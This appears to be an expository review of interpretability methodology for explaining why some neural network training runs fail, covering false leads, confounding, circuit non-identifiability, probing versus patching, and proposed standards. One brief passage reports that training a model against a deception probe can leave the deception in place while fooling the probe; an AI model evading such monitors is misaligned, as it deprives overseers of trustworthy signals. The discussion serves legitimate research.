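If a study compares only one successful model with one failed model, every difference between them matches the difference in outcome, so the comparison alone isn't enough to distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

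These figures assume that the features are independent of one another and that each is present half the time. In real networks, features often occur together. Ten runs would still produce about 20 false leads on average, but the leads would come in groups, and a group of related features looks more convincing than it should. Rare features produce fewer false leads, about 0.1 in ten runs if each feature is present in only a tenth of runs. Continuous measurements produce more, because the researcher can choose the cut-off after seeing the results. A random ranking puts the five successful runs all at the top or all at the bottom with probability 2/252, which gives about 79 false leads among 10,000 measurements.

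With small networks, the researcher can train ten more runs and check which leads still hold. A false lead has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding in all ten. With large models, ten more runs may cost too much, so the researcher has to intervene on the model instead. If a patch restores the behaviour, the result is hard to dismiss as a coincidence, unless the researcher tried hundreds of patches and reported only the best one.

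*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. When they analysed the scans without correcting for the number of brain regions tested, some regions appeared to respond. The paper describes a related problem with probes on BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes at every layer told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

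If a probe reads a quantity from the failed model slightly better than guessing, the mechanism may be weak or absent. The researcher should try the same probe on an untrained copy of the model before concluding that training produced part of the mechanism.

### Common causes and consequences of success

Models that differ in success usually differ in many other ways. In the bracket networks that Li and colleagues studied, the presence of heads that track violations predicted whether a network learned the nesting rule. But none of the one-layer networks had such heads, and none learned the rule, so across all 270 networks the two would be correlated even if the heads didn't help networks learn the rule. This is confounding, where a third factor, here depth, affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. The heads still predicted learning among two-layer and three-layer networks separately,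 so depth explained only part of the correlation.

Comparing runs that differ only in their seed removes the confounders that a researcher controls, such as depth and data, but not those that arise during training. For example, the successful run may learn faster, which would put it ahead in many skills at any given step. Comparing checkpoints with the same overall loss, instead of the same number of steps, should reduce this problem.

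A difference can also be a result of success. Just before a successful multiplication network writes a middle digit, a probe could probably predict from its activations whether the correct digit is greater than 4. The same kind of probe would do badly on a network that gets the middle digits wrong. The gap in probe accuracy would be large and repeatable, but it would show only that one network has computed the correct digit and the other hasn't.

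Li and colleagues suggest something like this may explain their sign-matching heads, which interfered with the rule they predicted. The heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Other structures are left over from early training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give the example of neurons that respond to only one category, which researchers once hoped would make networks easy to interpret. Later work found that these neurons form early in training and harm performance.

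Saved checkpoints can show which change came first, but order alone doesn't establish cause, because many changes come before any given skill, such as the early collapse in dimensions that Billa measured. A better test is to alter when the suspected mechanism appears. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Chen and co-workers on language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure and later improve sharply at grammar. Chen and co-workers manipulated when the representation appeared and confirmed that it brought on the improvement. A researcher could similarly delay a suspected mechanism in a run that would otherwise succeed and check whether success also comes later.

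A developer who only needs a warning that a model will fail may not need to know why. Li and colleagues argue that predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs is worthwhile in itself. They studied 79 networks trained to turn statements into questions. Attention heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which networks had learned the right rule, although disabling those heads barely changed the results. A developer could use the heads to choose between finished models, but adding one to a failed model would probably not repair it.

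### More than one correct explanation

Even for a single network, the evidence may fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively for circuits.

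Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, all consistent with its activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The researchers call this non-identifiability, a statistical term for cases where more than one answer fits the data.

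The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, so language models may also have fewer interpretations, since they must use the same parts for many tasks. But the reduction levelled off after four functions, and nobody can list every interpretation of a language model to check.

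Successful networks can also differ from one another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. They concluded that all the networks represented each reordering as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. But several families of matrices work for this task, and networks trained from 50 different seeds learned different families. Most used two families, but some used more.

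A successful model shows only one way to succeed. If it uses a family of matrices that the failed model lacks, the failed model may not have needed that family, since models trained from other seeds succeed without it. Comparing the failed model with several successful ones helps, because every successful model should have whatever success requires. The researcher still has to describe that requirement at the right level of generality. For example, all the networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied represent reorderings as matrices, but they don't all use the same matrices.

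Circuits with different connections may still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts made of rarer or more common tokens. The circuits had different connections but generally worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of prompt also produced different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself. Anyone comparing the circuits of two models should therefore search each model several times and ignore differences no larger than those between searches of the same model.

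Alternative circuits aren't always equivalent, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits could not replace one another.

A better reply to non-identifiability is to make claims that don't depend on a unique explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends treating circuits as ways to intervene on a model unless researchers have ruled out the alternatives. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how reliable such claims can be by testing claims that a small set of attention heads is enough to carry a model's answer. For each test, they copied the heads' outputs from a second prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model now preferred that answer.

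Each claim was recorded before testing, along with a prediction of how many interventions it would take to confirm. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, a procedure that accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time confirmed 220 of 223 claims. On GPT-2 models, a less careful test that only checked whether any set scored above the threshold on 100 prompts accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

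Researchers can show that a set of heads is enough by finding one set that works. To show that no smaller set is enough, He and colleagues had to rule out every smaller set, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions when they tested all the pairs of heads in a model. In a diagnosis, too, showing that a patch restores the missing behaviour takes much less work than showing that nothing else would.

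### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. Suppose a network stores a quantity z in two places, x₁ and x₂, and its later layers read only x₁. A probe could combine the two copies like this:

estimate = a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂

The estimate is exactly z for any value of a. If a is 0, the probe reads only the copy that the network doesn't use, but its accuracy is still perfect.

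*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching gave different results in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image containing objects, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the same parts did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A gap in probe accuracy between a successful and a failed model can therefore reflect information that neither model uses, and the models can differ in ways that affect their answers even when the gap is small.

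Better ways of fitting probes reduce the problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted only to minimise prediction error read a quantity accurately, but that intervening along their directions did not change the model's behaviour as expected. Probes were largely faithful when the researchers also penalised large weights and used interventions to choose the penalty's strength. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness and found that the latents closest to its direction were not necessarily the ones the model used. They also had to intervene to identify which latents the model used.

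Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect. However, *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that models reliably stayed honest when the penalty from a deception probe and the restraint on how much training could change the model were both strong enough.

### Repairs that work for another reason

A successful repair is stronger evidence than a probe, but it shows only that the change was enough to fix the failure. Training the failed multiplication network to represent the running value repaired it. In similar experiments, putting spaces between the digits or adding easy problems also led to large improvements. Because several different changes can help, a successful repair doesn't establish what originally caused the failure.

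One plausible answer is that all these repairs help the network learn the same missing mechanism. But a repair can correctly identify what the failed model lacked without explaining why training never produced it.

Patches have the same limitation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied two-step questions, such as one about the Eiffel Tower whose intermediate step is France and whose answer is Paris. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 MLP neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate step to the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. Someone who had tested only one of these subsets could easily have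 mistaken it for the only cause.

Disabling neurons can also have a large effect when they carry no information specific to the question. In another model, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero during questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while disabling random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the neurons were about equally active on every question.

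Cross-model patching needs the same control. The researcher can take activations from the successful model as it works on a different problem and copy them into the failed model. If this rescues the failed model as well as the original patch did, the patch is supplying something general rather than the missing result.

Disabling the suspected mechanism in the successful model tests whether that model needs it, but finding little effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention of all heads, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, despite large changes on unfamiliar ones. They suggest that backup mechanisms compensated on the familiar strings.

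Repairs are more informative when researchers compare them with sham repairs, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they trained Llama on placeholder text.

Although a developer might reasonably settle for any repair that works, nobody can predict when it will stop working without knowing why it works. This matters most for safety training.

### Proposals for stricter standards

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It rates four families of methods, by the researchers' judgement rather than by measurement, and none meets all three standards. Probing passes on reproducibility but gets only a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because the concepts they find depend on their training data.

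For training failures, the most useful of these standards is prediction on new cases. Noting that a failed model lacks a previous-token head only describes that model. Meeting the standard means predicting, for runs that nobody has examined, that seeds without this head by a certain step will fail and that giving them the head will make them succeed. Howe's forecasts met the first part of this standard, but Howe did not test the second by installing the head in failed networks.

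Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study the whole training process. Most work on mechanisms explains how a finished model does something, but not why training produced a model that does it. They describe three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a property before a run ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the property. They warn that researchers could achieve these goals without understanding the training process, for instance by fitting a curve to past runs. They also point out that studies which average over seeds treat the differences between them as noise. Someone diagnosing a failed seed needs to explain those differences.

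One objection is that developers already improve models by trial and error, and that urgent safety problems can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but argue that fixes made without understanding tend to be brittle. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training.

Cost is a more serious obstacle, since few researchers can afford to train 20 large language models to explain one failure. Some checks are cheap because they don't require retraining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can scramble part of a trained model, and that 20 scrambled versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues also predicted the cost of their tests well, with 89% of the confirmed claims falling within the range they had recorded in advance. But these checks apply to claims about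 finished models, and testing why training failed to produce a mechanism still requires new training runs.
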